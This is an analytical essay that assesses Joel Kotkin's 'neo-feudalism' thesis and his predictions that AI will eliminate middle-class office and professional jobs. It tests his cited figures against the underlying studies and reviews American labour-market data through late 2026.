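# Joel Kotkin's warnings that AI and automation will hollow out the middle class

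## What does Joel Kotkin mean by neo-feudalism, and does the comparison hold?

Joel Kotkin, an American writer on cities, population and social class, uses "neo-feudalism" for the society he sees coming, with a small, closed elite, little upward mobility and a growing class without property. He argues that the middle class of the rich democracies is losing its property and prospects to that elite, and that artificial intelligence will speed up the loss. Kotkin is a professor of urban studies at Chapman University, where, according to an author's note in The New Atlantis' *Correspondence* (2024), he directs the Center for Demographics and Policy. He is also executive editor of the website New Geography, writes regularly for The Daily Telegraph, and has published in UnHerd, City Journal, Quillette, American Affairs and, until late 2025, The Spectator. Critics on the left call him a conservative,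 but in an interview for the Hoover Institution's *Joel Kotkin On America's Neo-Feudalism* (2022) he called himself more of a liberal, and his book "more Marxist than conservative".

### Four classes

In *The Coming of Neo-Feudalism* (2020), subtitled *A Warning to the Global Middle Class*, Kotkin divides society into four classes, two rising and two sinking. He models them on the estates of France before the Revolution, where the clergy formed the First Estate, the nobility the Second and everyone else the Third.

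The tech oligarchs, Kotkin's term for the owners and leaders of the largest technology companies, take the place of the nobility. They are defined by their ownership of enormous fortunes and of the channels through which information travels. The clerisy, which takes the place of the clergy, consists of the people who dominate universities, media, culture and the upper professions. *Kotkin, Neo-Feudalism* (David Kopp, 2020) notes that Kotkin borrowed the word from the poet Samuel Taylor Coleridge. The clerisy has power over opinion because, as priests once did, its members justify the order to everyone else and shut out those who dissent. In *Our Neo-Feudal Future* (2021), Kotkin gives two estimates of its size, about 15 per cent of the American workforce (from the writer Michael Lind) and about 2.4 million people (from the political scientist Charles Murray). The first is roughly ten times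 the second, so it is unclear exactly who belongs to this class.

The yeomanry ranks below them and consists of small-business owners, minor property owners, skilled workers and private-sector professionals. The new serfs, at the bottom, are workers who own little and have no realistic prospect of owning more. Kotkin uses "yeomanry" slightly inconsistently. In a passage that the economist Arnold Kling quotes in his review for Econlib, the term covers the whole Third Estate, including the serfs. Elsewhere, Kotkin distinguishes the yeomanry from the serfs by whether they own property.

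Property matters to Kotkin because he thinks self-government depends on it. His 2019 American Affairs essay, *America's Drift toward Feudalism*, connects widespread ownership with the politics of ancient Athens and Rome and with the American founders' idea of a republic. He calls small owners the "ballast" of democratic life. In his view, a state that gives its citizens benefits and entertainment but no property expects little of them, and he describes their condition with Tocqueville's phrase "perpetual childhood". Upward mobility matters too, because it is how people without property acquire it. Kotkin cites research finding that about 90 per cent of Americans born in 1940 earned more than their parents as adults, compared with 50 per cent of those born in the 1980s. He adds that home ownership among Americans aged 25 to 34 fell from 45.4 per cent in 2000 to 37 per cent in 2016. If young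 people cannot buy property, the class of small owners gains no new members and ownership depends on inheritance.

### Land and platforms

Medieval nobles drew their power from control of land and the right to bear arms. Today's tech aristocracy, Kotkin writes in a passage that appears in Claremont Review of Books' *Return of the Old Regime*, draws its power largely from "natural monopolies" in web-based business. A natural monopoly is a market that one supplier can serve better or more cheaply than several can. Online marketplaces tend to become natural monopolies because buyers and sellers each go where the other is. Once one site has both, a newcomer has little to offer either, and anyone who wants to trade must accept the incumbent's fees, rankings and rules. Kotkin calls what these firms occupy "digital territory" and compares their seizure of it to the barbarian conquests after the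 fall of Rome.

Some of the serfs in this comparison depend on digital platforms for their living. James Marriott (2025), in *Tech Bros Threaten to Make Serfs of Us All*, gives the plainest examples: people who sell goods on Amazon, take instructions from Uber's app or make videos for YouTube. Kotkin also has in mind a second kind of dependence, which Kopp describes. Users hand over personal data in return for free services and so become "digital serfs" who own no part of what they help to produce.

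In the Los Angeles Review of Books, Jodi Dean, a left-wing political theorist who shares the neo-feudal thesis but not Kotkin's politics, likened platforms to the lord's watermill, where peasants had to grind their grain and pay for the service. This is a better medieval comparison than land, because Amazon sellers likewise have their own goods but pay to sell them through a platform they cannot easily avoid.

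Kotkin's evidence for this is mostly about market share. The political scientist Jon Schaff, in Front Porch Republic's *Calling For A 21st-Century Magna Carta* (2020), quotes the book's figures of nearly 90 per cent of search advertising for Google, and 75 per cent of American ebook sales and nearly 40 per cent of the world's cloud business for Amazon. These shares show dominance over customers, but not how many people depend on a platform for their income, which the comparison with serfs requires. In *The Return To Serfdom*, Kotkin puts 20 to 30 per cent of working-age people in the United States and western Europe, up to 162 million, in what he calls the "precariat", but he defines that group by its insecure hours and low pay, not by its use of platforms.

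### How AI entered the argument

Kotkin's class scheme predates his worry about AI. In *The New Class Conflict* (2014), he set the oligarchs of Silicon Valley and the clerisy against a declining yeomanry. Automation and AI had a secondary role in his 2019 American Affairs essay, where he argued that they might devalue labour further and so make people more dependent on the state. From 2023 they were central to his argument. In July of that year, in *Artificial Intelligence is the Crack Cocaine of the Digital Age*, he called AI a "force multiplier" for the large tech firms. In September, in *Blue Collar Workers Are Our Only Hope*, he and the business analyst Marshall Toplansky predicted that AI would accelerate the "feudalisation of the West". He has continued to write about AI, including a June 2026 article on the public backlash against it.

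The 2020 book makes more modest claims about automation. It has a late chapter called "The Technological Challenge", and Schaff quotes a passage in which Kotkin follows the novelist Wendell Berry in asking what people are for. Kotkin warns there that an economy that prizes labour-saving above all may increase dependence on the state and rob willing workers of their dignity. The Kirk Center's review, *The Coming of Neo-Feudalism*, lists automated jobs as one of several pressures that could bring the middle class down, along with unpayable debts and unaffordable cities. In *A New Age of Feudalism for the Working Class?* (2020), an article that shares passages with the book, Kotkin grants that past fears of automation were often overstated, since technology created jobs as well as destroying them, and the new jobs often paid better. He then discusses how Amazon and Tesla treat their current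 workers, without addressing how many they might replace.

The book's more distinctive point is that tech firms make a great deal of money with few employees. Quillette's 2020 review, *The Coming of Neo-Feudalism*, repeats the claim that Google and Facebook make 300 times the revenue per employee of General Motors or Home Depot. That cannot be right, because it would mean tens of millions of dollars for every Google employee, and the real figure in 2019 was about $1.4 million. Google and Facebook do make more per employee than the older firms, but only a few times more.

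Kotkin's account of who is harmed also changed between 2020 and 2023. The earlier writing is mostly about warehouse workers, gig workers and shopkeepers. In the 2023 article, Kotkin and Toplansky expect the larger upheaval among "symbolic analysts", people paid to work with information, such as programmers and consultants. This is hard to reconcile with the four classes, because Kotkin's 2019 essay placed consultants and lawyers in the clerisy. If AI affects these people as he expects, part of a ruling class will decline along with the yeomanry.

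### Is it feudalism?

Kotkin took his definition of feudalism from the French historian Marc Bloch, and Kopp's review reproduces it. Under that definition, a feudal society is strongly hierarchical, binds inferiors to superiors through a web of personal obligations, has closed classes that persist, and keeps the great majority in a permanent serf-like status. Kotkin's own evidence shows that the present meets the first condition and little else. Personal obligation is missing, as he concedes when he writes that the new order has no vassals doing homage to their lords. The classes are less open than they were, but half of the Americans born in the 1980s still out-earned their parents. *Our Neo-Feudal Future* puts the yeomanry at close to 50 per cent of the population, down from 61 per cent in 1971, which is still too large a share for the great majority to be serfs. This evidence could describe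 a society moving towards Bloch's feudalism, but not one that has reached it.

The technology critic Evgeny Morozov tests the comparison more strictly in *Critique of Techno-Feudal Reason* (2022). He names Kotkin as the right's most vocal advocate of the thesis but mainly criticizes the left. Morozov observes that people who talk of a return to feudalism mean two different things by "feudalism".

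For Marxists, feudalism is an economic system. Peasants had their own tools and livestock and ran their own production, and the lord openly took part of what they produced, by custom or law, backed by violence. Under capitalism, nobody needs to threaten workers, because they have to sell their labour to live. Most non-Marxist historians treat feudalism as a political system in which private powers rule arbitrarily and their subjects have no appeal. They contrast it with the modern state, whose citizens have rights against the powerful.

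Kotkin's claims hold up poorly under the economic definition. Amazon's warehouse workers own none of the equipment they use and work because they need the wage, which is capitalism, however harsh the conditions. Uber drivers are closer to the feudal case because they supply their own cars and give up a share of their earnings, a similarity Dean emphasizes. But Uber takes its share through contracts and market position rather than armed force, and drivers can leave. This kind of leverage is also not new. *Technofeudalism versus Total Capitalism*, a review in American Affairs, notes that supermarkets have had similar power over their suppliers for decades and that French farmers were protesting against it as early as the 1960s.

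AI weakens the economic comparison with feudalism. A lord needed his peasants because he lived off what they produced. In the future Kotkin fears, the owners of the machines need hardly anyone, and money flows down, as public payments or a basic income, to people who produce no surplus. Ancient Rome is a closer match, and Kotkin draws that comparison himself in *Our Neo-Feudal Future*. He writes that imported slaves displaced small farmers and artisans until about 3 per cent of the population held more than 75 per cent of all property. His argument about AI is the same with machines in place of slaves, though he presents this displacement as a step towards feudalism rather than feudalism itself.

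Kotkin's comparison is stronger under the political definition. In the Hoover interview he contrasts the tech oligarchs with the robber barons of the nineteenth century, who could overcharge people but could not teach them how to think. A company that decides who may speak or trade on its platform, under rules it writes and enforces itself, exercises private power of the kind Morozov describes. But Kotkin develops this part of the comparison least. Bradford Littlejohn complains in American Reformer's *The Specter of a New Serfdom* that Kotkin almost ignores private governance by Big Tech in the book and focuses on weaker parallels, including the concentration of wealth in giant cities, which is very unlike feudalism.

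Morozov also describes a more cautious position, which he calls weaker but analytically clearer. Someone who can identify a feudal dynamic and find it at work today may speak of "re-feudalization", even if no new feudal system is in sight. Most of Kotkin's argument holds up in that form: property is concentrating, mobility has slowed, and private firms hold powers over public debate that no court or electorate gave them. Kotkin's own wording is often more careful than his book's title. In 2021 he wrote of a social order "with feudal elements", and in the Hoover interview he said the best American parallel was probably the Gilded Age, a thoroughly capitalist period.

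The reviewer for Quillette raised the most awkward difficulty for the political reading, which is that feudal kings were weak and power was scattered among the lords, whereas Kotkin expects the state to grow stronger. Kotkin's answer in the book, which Schaff quotes, is that the new oligarchy is "grafted onto a powerful central state", so he knows he is describing a hybrid. This reply is stronger than it first appears, because the three estates on which he based his scheme outlived the scattered lordships of the Middle Ages and lasted, under a strong French monarchy, until 1789. But it also suggests that he chose the wrong label, since a society of fixed ranks beneath a powerful state resembles the France of Louis XIV more than the Europe of the year 1000.

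Other reviewers dispute Kotkin's account of the Middle Ages. The one in Chronicles argues that feudalism gave serfs more chance to rise than ancient slavery had and spread property more widely, so Henry VIII's seizure of the monasteries would be a better precedent for today's concentration of wealth. Kling criticizes Kotkin's use of evidence, an objection that would apply whatever Kotkin called the new order. He finds the thesis persuasive on the whole, but says that Kotkin presents only the data that fit a story of middle-class decline, does not engage with economists who dispute it, such as Russ Roberts and Michael Strain, and often cites journalists' rhetoric where a reader would expect research.

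## Which jobs and wages does Kotkin say AI threatens, and how good is his evidence?

Kotkin expects AI to do to office workers what earlier machines did to factory workers. Kotkin and Toplansky (2025) make the case most fully in *AI and the Future of Society and Economy*, predicting that AI will undermine much of both middle-class and working-class employment, and that manual workers will not bear most of the damage this time. Kotkin (2026) goes further in *Goodbye, Information Age*, a May article in UnHerd, arguing that information work is ceasing to be the surest route to a good living and that people who make and repair physical things will do better.

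### Kai-Fu Lee's rule

Kotkin and Toplansky judge which jobs are at risk using a rule from Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist who previously held senior posts at Google and Microsoft. In *AI Superpowers* (2018), Lee rated jobs by how much discretion the worker has and how much the work involves dealing with people. A job is most at risk when it is formulaic and needs little human contact. In his 2023 article on blue-collar workers, Kotkin wrote that an insurance company's chief executive, for example, might be safe, but one of its analysts would not be.

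The chapter's main example of a doomed job is the car insurance adjuster, who assesses damage and works out what the insurer should pay. Kotkin and Toplansky describe the work as procedural, with little discretion and almost no human interaction, so it scores poorly on both scales. Adjusters might dispute this, since they also interview claimants and argue with garages about repair bills.

The radiologist is a harder case because the job is increasingly formulaic but still involves people. Kotkin and Toplansky write that software can do more and more of the work of finding a tumour on a scan, but not the work of telling patients they have cancer and preparing them for treatment. Lee calls this a "human veneer", where AI does much of the technical work while a person deals with the public. Kotkin and Toplansky conclude that AI may take over a large part of the job, or create new specialties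 within it, without replacing radiologists altogether.

Elsewhere the chapter states the rule less carefully, so that either weakness alone is enough to doom a job, including the radiologist's. Its discussion of work ends with a goodbye to "my son the radiologist" and a hello to "my son, the plumber". When Kotkin reused the line in May 2026, he dropped the radiologist and said goodbye only to the computer geek.

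He was right to drop the radiologist. By 2025 American hospitals were offering a record number of training places in diagnostic radiology, and radiologists earned far more on average than they had ten years earlier, although software for reading scans had been on sale for most of that time. Demand probably held up because doctors keep ordering more scans, radiologists do much besides reading images, and hospitals still want a physician to answer for the result. Human contact is a weaker explanation, because the doctor who ordered the scan usually gives the patient the news. For evidence, the chapter describes a Stanford comparison in which an algorithm detected breast cancer with 94.5 per cent accuracy, against 88.1 per cent for radiologists, and took 2.5 seconds per image instead of 11.8. It cites a post on a website called AI VYX rather than the study, and even if the numbers are right,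 they cover only one of a radiologist's tasks.

Lee's rule also predicts wages poorly, because pay can rise in one formulaic job and fall in another that is equally formulaic. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, the economists Autor and Thompson (2026) compare accounting clerks with inventory clerks, whose routine tasks computers took over in the same period. For accounting clerks, computers removed the simple parts of the job and left the parts that needed training, so fewer people did the work but their pay rose. For inventory clerks, computers removed the parts that needed expertise, so more people could do the work and pay fell. The effect on pay depends on whether a machine takes over the easy or the expert part of a job, which neither of Lee's scales measures.

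### Losers and winners

Kotkin's list of threatened jobs has grown well beyond those at risk under Lee's rule. The chapter begins with service jobs that women have long dominated, such as executive assistants, cashiers, bank employees and office managers. It adds warehouse staff, sales executives, HR managers, accountants and coders. It also includes actors, writers and journalists, because AI relies on past work and could copy theirs or turn it into derivative products. By May 2025, Kotkin had added lawyers, college professors and psychologists (UnHerd, 2025). Psychologists have about as much human contact as anyone, so under Lee's rule they should be among the safest. *How AI Helps Tech Giants* (Kotkin, 2024) offers one piece of evidence that AI threatens them, a prototype chatbot that students of the psychologist Martin Seligman built from his writings. Seligman agrees that it gives much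 the same advice he would.

The chapter cites white-collar cuts at Meta and Lyft and a hiring pause at IBM as signs that the losses have begun. It relies partly on a 2023 Wall Street Journal article, available on Portside as *The Disappearing White-Collar Job*. That article attributes the layoffs of the time to overhiring and rising interest rates, and predicts that AI will help make them permanent. It also quotes an IBM spokesman denying a blanket hiring pause.

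Kotkin expects fewer winners, among them a small number of elite AI engineers who will earn a great deal, at least until machines can replace them too. In *The AI Revolution Will Crush the Blue States*, Kotkin (2025) adds mechanical and chemical engineers and robot designers. Above all, he expects gains for skilled manual workers such as mechanics, machinists, pipe fitters and oil riggers. His stated rule does not explain why, since a machinist has little contact with the public and often works to a fixed specification. Dexterity protects these workers, because robots still struggle with physical work in cramped or unfamiliar places. Lee's book puts manual jobs on a separate chart that takes this into account, but the chapter leaves it out. Kotkin relies instead on the AI entrepreneur Rony Abovitz, who told him in August 2023 that robots were unlikely to match such skills in the next decade,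 which means before about 2033.

The May 2026 article has more evidence of demand for trades. Kotkin reports an estimate of 600,000 new manufacturing jobs this decade and a shortage of 340,000 welders in 2024. He also reports that Ford struggled to fill 5,000 mechanics' jobs, some paying $150,000. He acknowledges that part of the demand comes from an ageing workforce, and that the return of industry from abroad has so far raised output rather than employment. He cites a 2023 survey in which 83 per cent of Generation Z thought a skilled trade could be a better path to economic security than college, but the survey doesn't measure what the trades pay.

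Many of the manual jobs America is adding are very different from the ones at Ford. The Wall Street Journal article reports a Labor Department projection of which 20 occupations would add the most jobs through 2031. About two-thirds were blue-collar jobs, such as care aides, cooks and freight movers, that paid around $32,000 a year. The fast-growing occupations that required a degree paid around $100,000.

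### Why pay would fall

Kotkin bases his argument about wages on supply and demand. In June 2025 he wrote in UnHerd that as AI grows there will be too few jobs for graduates, and that employers with so many candidates to choose from will not pay well. He connects this with "elite overproduction", the idea that a society trains more people for high positions than there are positions.

The same article contains facts that weaken the argument. College enrolment has fallen by roughly 15 per cent since 2011, and Kotkin expects 700,000 fewer people to enter high school in 2029 than in 2010. A shrinking supply of graduates should support their pay, so AI would lower it only if it reduced demand for graduates faster than their numbers fell. The chapter has little evidence on this beyond some findings about freelancers and a poll in which 82 per cent of millennials feared that AI would reduce their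 pay. Kotkin could draw a better argument from Autor and Thompson's example of inventory clerks. If AI takes over the expert part of programming, more people will be able to do the job, and pay could fall even while the number of programmers rises.

His reasoning about graduates also applies to the trades. If many young people follow his advice and displaced office workers join them, plumbers will also face many more competitors, and many of their customers will have less to spend.

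Kotkin never quite reconciles his hopes for the trades with his darkest prediction. In the chapter, he warns that AI could leave a large part of the population "economically redundant" and a majority dependent on the generosity of a digital elite. In the 2026 article, he calls the move towards physical production potentially very good news for the majority of young Americans, who lack a four-year degree. Both could be true if the trades prospered until robots caught up, but he does not describe such a sequence. The 600,000 manufacturing jobs would in any case employ only about one American worker in 250. Lind (2026), whose estimate of the clerisy's size Kotkin has used, agrees that AI is more likely to destroy upper-middle-class jobs than lower-middle-class ones, but thinks people exaggerate the problem. Lind's view is easier to defend because it does not depend on a majority becoming redundant.

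### Four figures and their sources

Kotkin and Toplansky credit McKinsey with a forecast that 12 million or more people in the United States will have to look for other work by 2030. Their source is McKinsey's *Generative AI and the Future of Work in America* (2023), which estimated how many people might need to change occupation by then. The estimate includes people who would move straight from one occupation to another without becoming unemployed. McKinsey attributed the moves to several causes, including automation, online shopping and an ageing population, and expected total employment to grow. It expected most of the moves to come from office support, customer service, food service and similar work, and thought AI would mostly change professional jobs rather than eliminate them. The figure therefore supports Kotkin's worry about office assistants but not his larger claim about the professions.

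**Freelancers after ChatGPT.** The chapter claims that freelance work in software "declined markedly", along with pay, within months of AI's emergence, but the research it then describes was about copywriters and graphic designers. Xiang Hui and colleagues used employment histories from the freelancing site Upwork. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) summarizes their method, which compared freelancers in the occupations most exposed to ChatGPT and image generators with freelancers in less affected ones, before and after the tools appeared. If jobs and pay in the two groups would otherwise have changed in parallel, the gap that opened between them is the effect of AI. Freelancers who offered writing services got 2 per cent fewer jobs a month and earned 5 per cent less.

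For software, the early evidence pointed the other way. *AI and Jobs* (2023), a study with a similar design, found that translators lost work and income after ChatGPT's release while web developers gained both. Kotkin's articles of March 2024 and May 2025 nevertheless leave out the copywriters and designers and keep the claim about software. The developers' gains might not last, since according to the study a tool may help workers until it passes an "inflection point" and then begin to replace them. AI systems write far better code now than they did in 2023, so Kotkin could still be right about programmers, but the research he used did not show it.

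Other studies of freelancers give him partial support. *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023) also found that demand fell substantially in the markets most exposed to AI. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) summarizes research by Teutloff and colleagues, who found that in work AI complements, such as machine-learning programming, demand rose for skilled freelancers and fell for novices. This fits Kotkin's claim that software firms can do without junior programmers. But online freelancing is a small part of the labour market and consists mostly of short individual contracts, so the results may not apply to permanent employees who work in teams.

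In *When the AI Revolution is Over, Trades May Be the Only Jobs*, Kotkin (2026) writes that MIT predicts at least 10 per cent of American jobs are at risk. He repeated this in May and named no study either time. The closest match is *The Iceberg Index*, by Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025), several of whom work at MIT. *The Iceberg Index* measures AI exposure, meaning how much of a job AI could technically do, as a share of the wage value of the job's skills. The researchers listed more than 32,000 skills across 923 occupations, matched them to over 13,000 AI tools, and counted a skill as automatable if tools existed that a language model could use to perform it. The skills AI could perform accounted for 11.7 per cent of the value of American wages, or about $1.2 trillion.

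If this is Kotkin's source, he has presented a share of wages as a share of jobs and a measure of exposure as a forecast. The exposed 11.7 per cent of wages is spread across parts of many jobs, and Chopra and colleagues state that the index "does not predict job losses". They compare it to a map of earthquake zones, which shows where damage could occur but not when. In their example, AI may be able to do much of a financial analyst's document processing without replacing the analyst. Future losses could still exceed the figure, since it leaves out robots and covers only the tools of 2025.

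Kotkin has repeatedly written that, in a recent survey, two-thirds of business leaders expected ChatGPT to lead to large layoffs of white-collar workers within five years. The chapter cites a group of 2023 references for this, but the Wall Street Journal article among them contains no such survey. The figure probably comes from a poll of 1,000 business leaders by the job-advice site ResumeBuilder.com in February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT's launch. According to Virtualization Review (2023), 32 per cent thought ChatGPT would definitely lead to layoffs within five years and 31 per cent thought it probably would.

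That poll asked whether workers would lose their jobs, not whether the layoffs would be large or white-collar. Williams (2023) noted in Fortune that it included only leaders who used ChatGPT or planned to. Among those whose companies had not yet started using it, just 28 per cent expected layoffs. Nearly half of the companies using ChatGPT said it had already replaced workers, which is hard to believe of a tool that was only weeks old.

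Kotkin called the survey recent in March 2024, said in May 2025 that it was from "earlier this month", and called it recent again in May 2026. Whatever the survey's exact source, the May 2025 date must be wrong, because he was already quoting the survey in March 2024. The five-year prediction, counted from February 2023, ends in early 2028, but a reader of the 2026 article would count to 2031.

Newer surveys would have given Kotkin better evidence. Fortune (2025) reports that 41 per cent of employers in a World Economic Forum survey expected to cut staff within five years because of AI. The survey covered 1,000 firms with more than 14 million workers. *99% of CEOs Expect AI Layoffs by 2028* (Deiparine, 2026) describes a survey by the consultancy Mercer in which almost every chief executive expected at least some reduction within two years. Finance chiefs were less pessimistic in a survey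 covered by Fortune (2026). Small firms planned to hire more technical staff and larger ones to keep their numbers steady, though one of the researchers would not rule out losses by 2028. These are all expectations, and "at least some" could mean a handful of posts in a company of thousands.

### Can AI replace workers without raising productivity?

Kotkin and Toplansky also think digital technology has done little for the economy. They credit the economist Robert Gordon with showing that the internet has had little overall effect on productivity or growth over the past 15 years, and add that it has increased inequality. They think AI "simply amplifies digitalisation".

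This is hard to reconcile with mass displacement. Labour productivity is output divided by hours worked, so if machines replace many workers and output holds up, productivity has to rise. The Wall Street Journal article gives the example of Guidehouse, a consultancy that had expected to need about 50,000 staff to reach $10 billion in revenue. Its chief executive thought that with AI, 40,000 might be enough, which would raise revenue per employee from $200,000 to $250,000. If firms across the economy did the same and the displaced workers stayed idle, the gain would appear in national productivity figures. Guidehouse had only about 16,500 employees at the time, so it was planning to hire fewer people, not to dismiss any.

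Kotkin could answer that displaced workers will move into less productive jobs. If offices became more efficient while more people waited tables, average national productivity might barely change. That would fit both weak productivity growth and his argument about pay, but it would leave many people in worse jobs rather than make most people redundant.

He could also say that AI is more powerful than the internet, so Gordon's findings are a poor guide to it. Gordon himself found that computers and the internet raised productivity growth for about a decade from the mid-1990s. Kotkin sometimes writes as if he believes AI is that powerful. The chapter repeats an estimate by the accounting firm PwC that AI will add $15.7 trillion to the global economy by 2030, and his March 2024 article calls AI a great opportunity for the economy as a whole. This view fits better with his expectation that machines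 will make so many people redundant, but to hold it he would have to give up the claim that AI merely extends a disappointing digital revolution.

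## Do labour-market data up to late 2026 show the middle class being hollowed out?

Hollowing out means the loss of jobs and households from the middle of the income range, whether people move up or down. Kotkin's warning is narrower, because he expects AI to move people down. Data supporting him would have to show a growing lower-income group, or falling employment or pay in the office and professional jobs he lists, after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. So far, only the data on workers in their early twenties in jobs exposed to AI come close, and economists disagree about how much of these workers' difficulty AI has caused.

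### The middle since 1971

Kotkin cites Pew Research Center figures showing that the share of American adults in middle-income households fell from 61 per cent in 1971 to 51 per cent in 2019. Pew counts a household as middle-income if its income is between two-thirds and twice the national median, adjusted for household size. Vision Monday, a trade magazine, reports a later update that put the share at 50 per cent in 2021. Between 1971 and 2021, the upper-income share of adults rose seven points, from 14 to 21 per cent, and the lower-income share rose four points, from 25 to 29 per cent. Pew measured the size of each group and did not follow individual families, so more people may have moved down than the net figures suggest, offset by others who moved up.

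AI cannot explain the decline in the middle class's share, which fell in each decade from 1971 to 2011 and then held steady until 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Pew Research Center (2024) counted all Americans, including children, and put the middle class at 51 per cent in 2023, too early to show much effect from AI.

Kotkin could make more of how income is divided. According to WTOP's *Why Is the Middle Class Shrinking?* (2024), middle-income households received 62 per cent of total income in 1970 and 43 per cent in 2022, while the upper-income share rose from 29 to 48 per cent. Much of that shift happened because there are now more upper-income households. Real incomes grew in every group, but fastest at the top. JBHE's *Pew Research Center Reports on Demographic Breakdown of the American Middle Class* gives increases of 78 per cent for upper-income households, 60 per cent for middle-income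 households and 55 per cent for lower-income households. These figures don't cover property, which matters most to Kotkin, and a household can have a middling income and no prospect of buying a home.

### Jobs and layoffs

Unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, which is low by American standards, although employers cut a net 6,000 jobs. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. The unemployment rate fell because the labour force shrank by about 178,000 that month, and it had shrunk by a million over the year. One economist Rainey quotes called the jobs report "awesomely strong", saying that nearly everyone who wants a job has one. Dean Baker, an economist quoted in Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), thought that average job growth of 47,000 a month over three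 months was enough to keep unemployment from rising, given almost no net immigration. Hourly wages rose 3 per cent over the year while prices rose 3.7 per cent, so the average worker's pay bought slightly less. That average covers cooks as well as accountants, so it does not show how middle-class pay changed.

Employers attribute few layoffs to AI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports that Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. American employers laid off or dismissed roughly 1.7 million people a month in 2024 and 2025, according to the government's survey of job turnover, so the layoffs attributed to AI come to about three in every thousand.

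The monthly numbers also vary widely. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks job cuts, found that employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 announced cuts in May 2026, about 40 per cent of that month's total. In October the number was 1,265, the lowest of the year. Some of these cuts may have had other causes, since a company that overhired may prefer to blame AI. Other cuts help pay for AI, even though it doesn't do the work those employees did. This is why Andy Challenger said the money for those roles is going, whether or not AI is replacing the jobs.

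A count of layoffs also misses people who were never hired. If a firm with 100 junior analysts stops replacing the 20 who leave each year, it has 20 fewer after a year without laying anyone off. Goldman tried to estimate this wider effect and put AI's net drag at about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June, more than twice the average number of layoffs. That is noticeable when the economy is adding only about 71,000 jobs a month, but over a year it comes to less than 0.1 per cent of American jobs.

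Workers report far more job losses to AI than companies do. *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers in summer 2026, in which about 3 per cent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023. Across the whole workforce that would be around five million people, more than twenty times Goldman's count. But the estimate is based on fewer than 40 respondents, who may not know why their employer let them go. About 9 per cent of those surveyed said AI had helped them get a promotion or advance in some other way.

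### Young workers in exposed jobs

The research closest to Kotkin's claim is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab. They used monthly records from ADP, the largest American payroll software provider, covering millions of workers at tens of thousands of firms. They sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure and tracked employment in each group by age. They also adjusted for changes that affected a whole firm. If a company hired less because interest rates had risen, for example, hiring should have fallen in both its exposed and unexposed jobs, so comparing the two would cancel out the effect.

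By September 2025, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen 16 per cent in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, relative to employment of the same age group in the least exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the exposed occupations held steady or grew.

The gap has since widened. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) extends the data to June 2026, using a slightly different measure. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen about 11 per cent since November 2022 in the more exposed occupations and grown about 10 per cent in the less exposed ones. Their employment in the more exposed occupations was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others, compared with 15 per cent a year earlier. About half of that gap comes from growth in the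 less exposed occupations, so it does not mean that one in five of these young workers had lost a job.

Most of the change came from firms hiring fewer young people, so little of it appears in layoff counts. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, and in those that rely on knowledge a newcomer can learn from textbooks or written procedures. Employment rose among experienced workers in occupations that depend more on knowledge gained through practice. This supports Kotkin on junior programmers, but not his expectation of a general decline in the professions. Such a decline could still follow, since a firm that trains few beginners now will have fewer experienced people to promote in ten years.

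Higher interest rates, remote work and disrupted schooling during the pandemic could also have hurt the same young people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap remained when they excluded technology firms and computer occupations, and when they controlled for interest rates and remote work. It also kept widening long after interest rates had peaked. But the gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use, and the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. The original 16 per cent figure depended on adjusting for each firm's overall hiring, and results with that adjustment now vary more with the choice of statistical model. The researchers describe their findings as patterns and do not claim that AI caused them.

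Kotkin concentrates on graduates, but young people without degrees may be doing worse. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), in a version with data to early 2026, ranks occupations by how much their exposure to AI grew as the technology improved. In the top quarter, the number of workers under 30 fell by about 9 per cent in three years, and the number of those without a bachelor's degree fell by about 15 per cent. In the bottom quarter, both numbers rose slightly. Many exposed jobs, such as customer service, do not require a degree, so Kotkin's advice to skip college would not protect people who take them.

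Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a study in March 2026 that looked for unemployment instead of missing jobs. Its researchers rated occupations by how much of the work people were using Claude to do. They then used the government's monthly household survey to compare the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30 per cent who had no measurable exposure. The exposed workers earned 47 per cent more on average and were almost four times as likely to have a graduate degree, so Kotkin is right that this technology reaches further up the income scale than earlier machines did. But their unemployment had not risen by a statistically detectable amount since ChatGPT's release. The method could detect a difference of about one percentage point, so it would have picked up a white-collar recession but not a small, gradual rise in unemployment.

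The same study found some support for the Stanford result. The rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started jobs in exposed occupations was 14 per cent lower than in 2022, though this was barely statistically significant. Workers over 25 showed no such drop. Evidence from abroad is similar. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a Danish study that found no discernible effect on total employment and a British one that found firms with high AI exposure had slowed hiring, particularly of juniors.

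### Graduates

Unemployment among recent graduates has eased lately, though it should have jumped by now if AI were shutting them out of work. *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026), a news report on data from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, gives a rate of 5.2 per cent for graduates aged 22 to 27 in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest in more than a year. The rate had risen from 3.6 per cent in March 2019 to 5.6 per cent in March 2026. *New U.S. college grads now have higher unemployment than the average worker* (Olson, 2026) shows that recent graduates lost their usual advantage over other workers in early 2019, nearly four years before ChatGPT, though the gap has since widened to a record.

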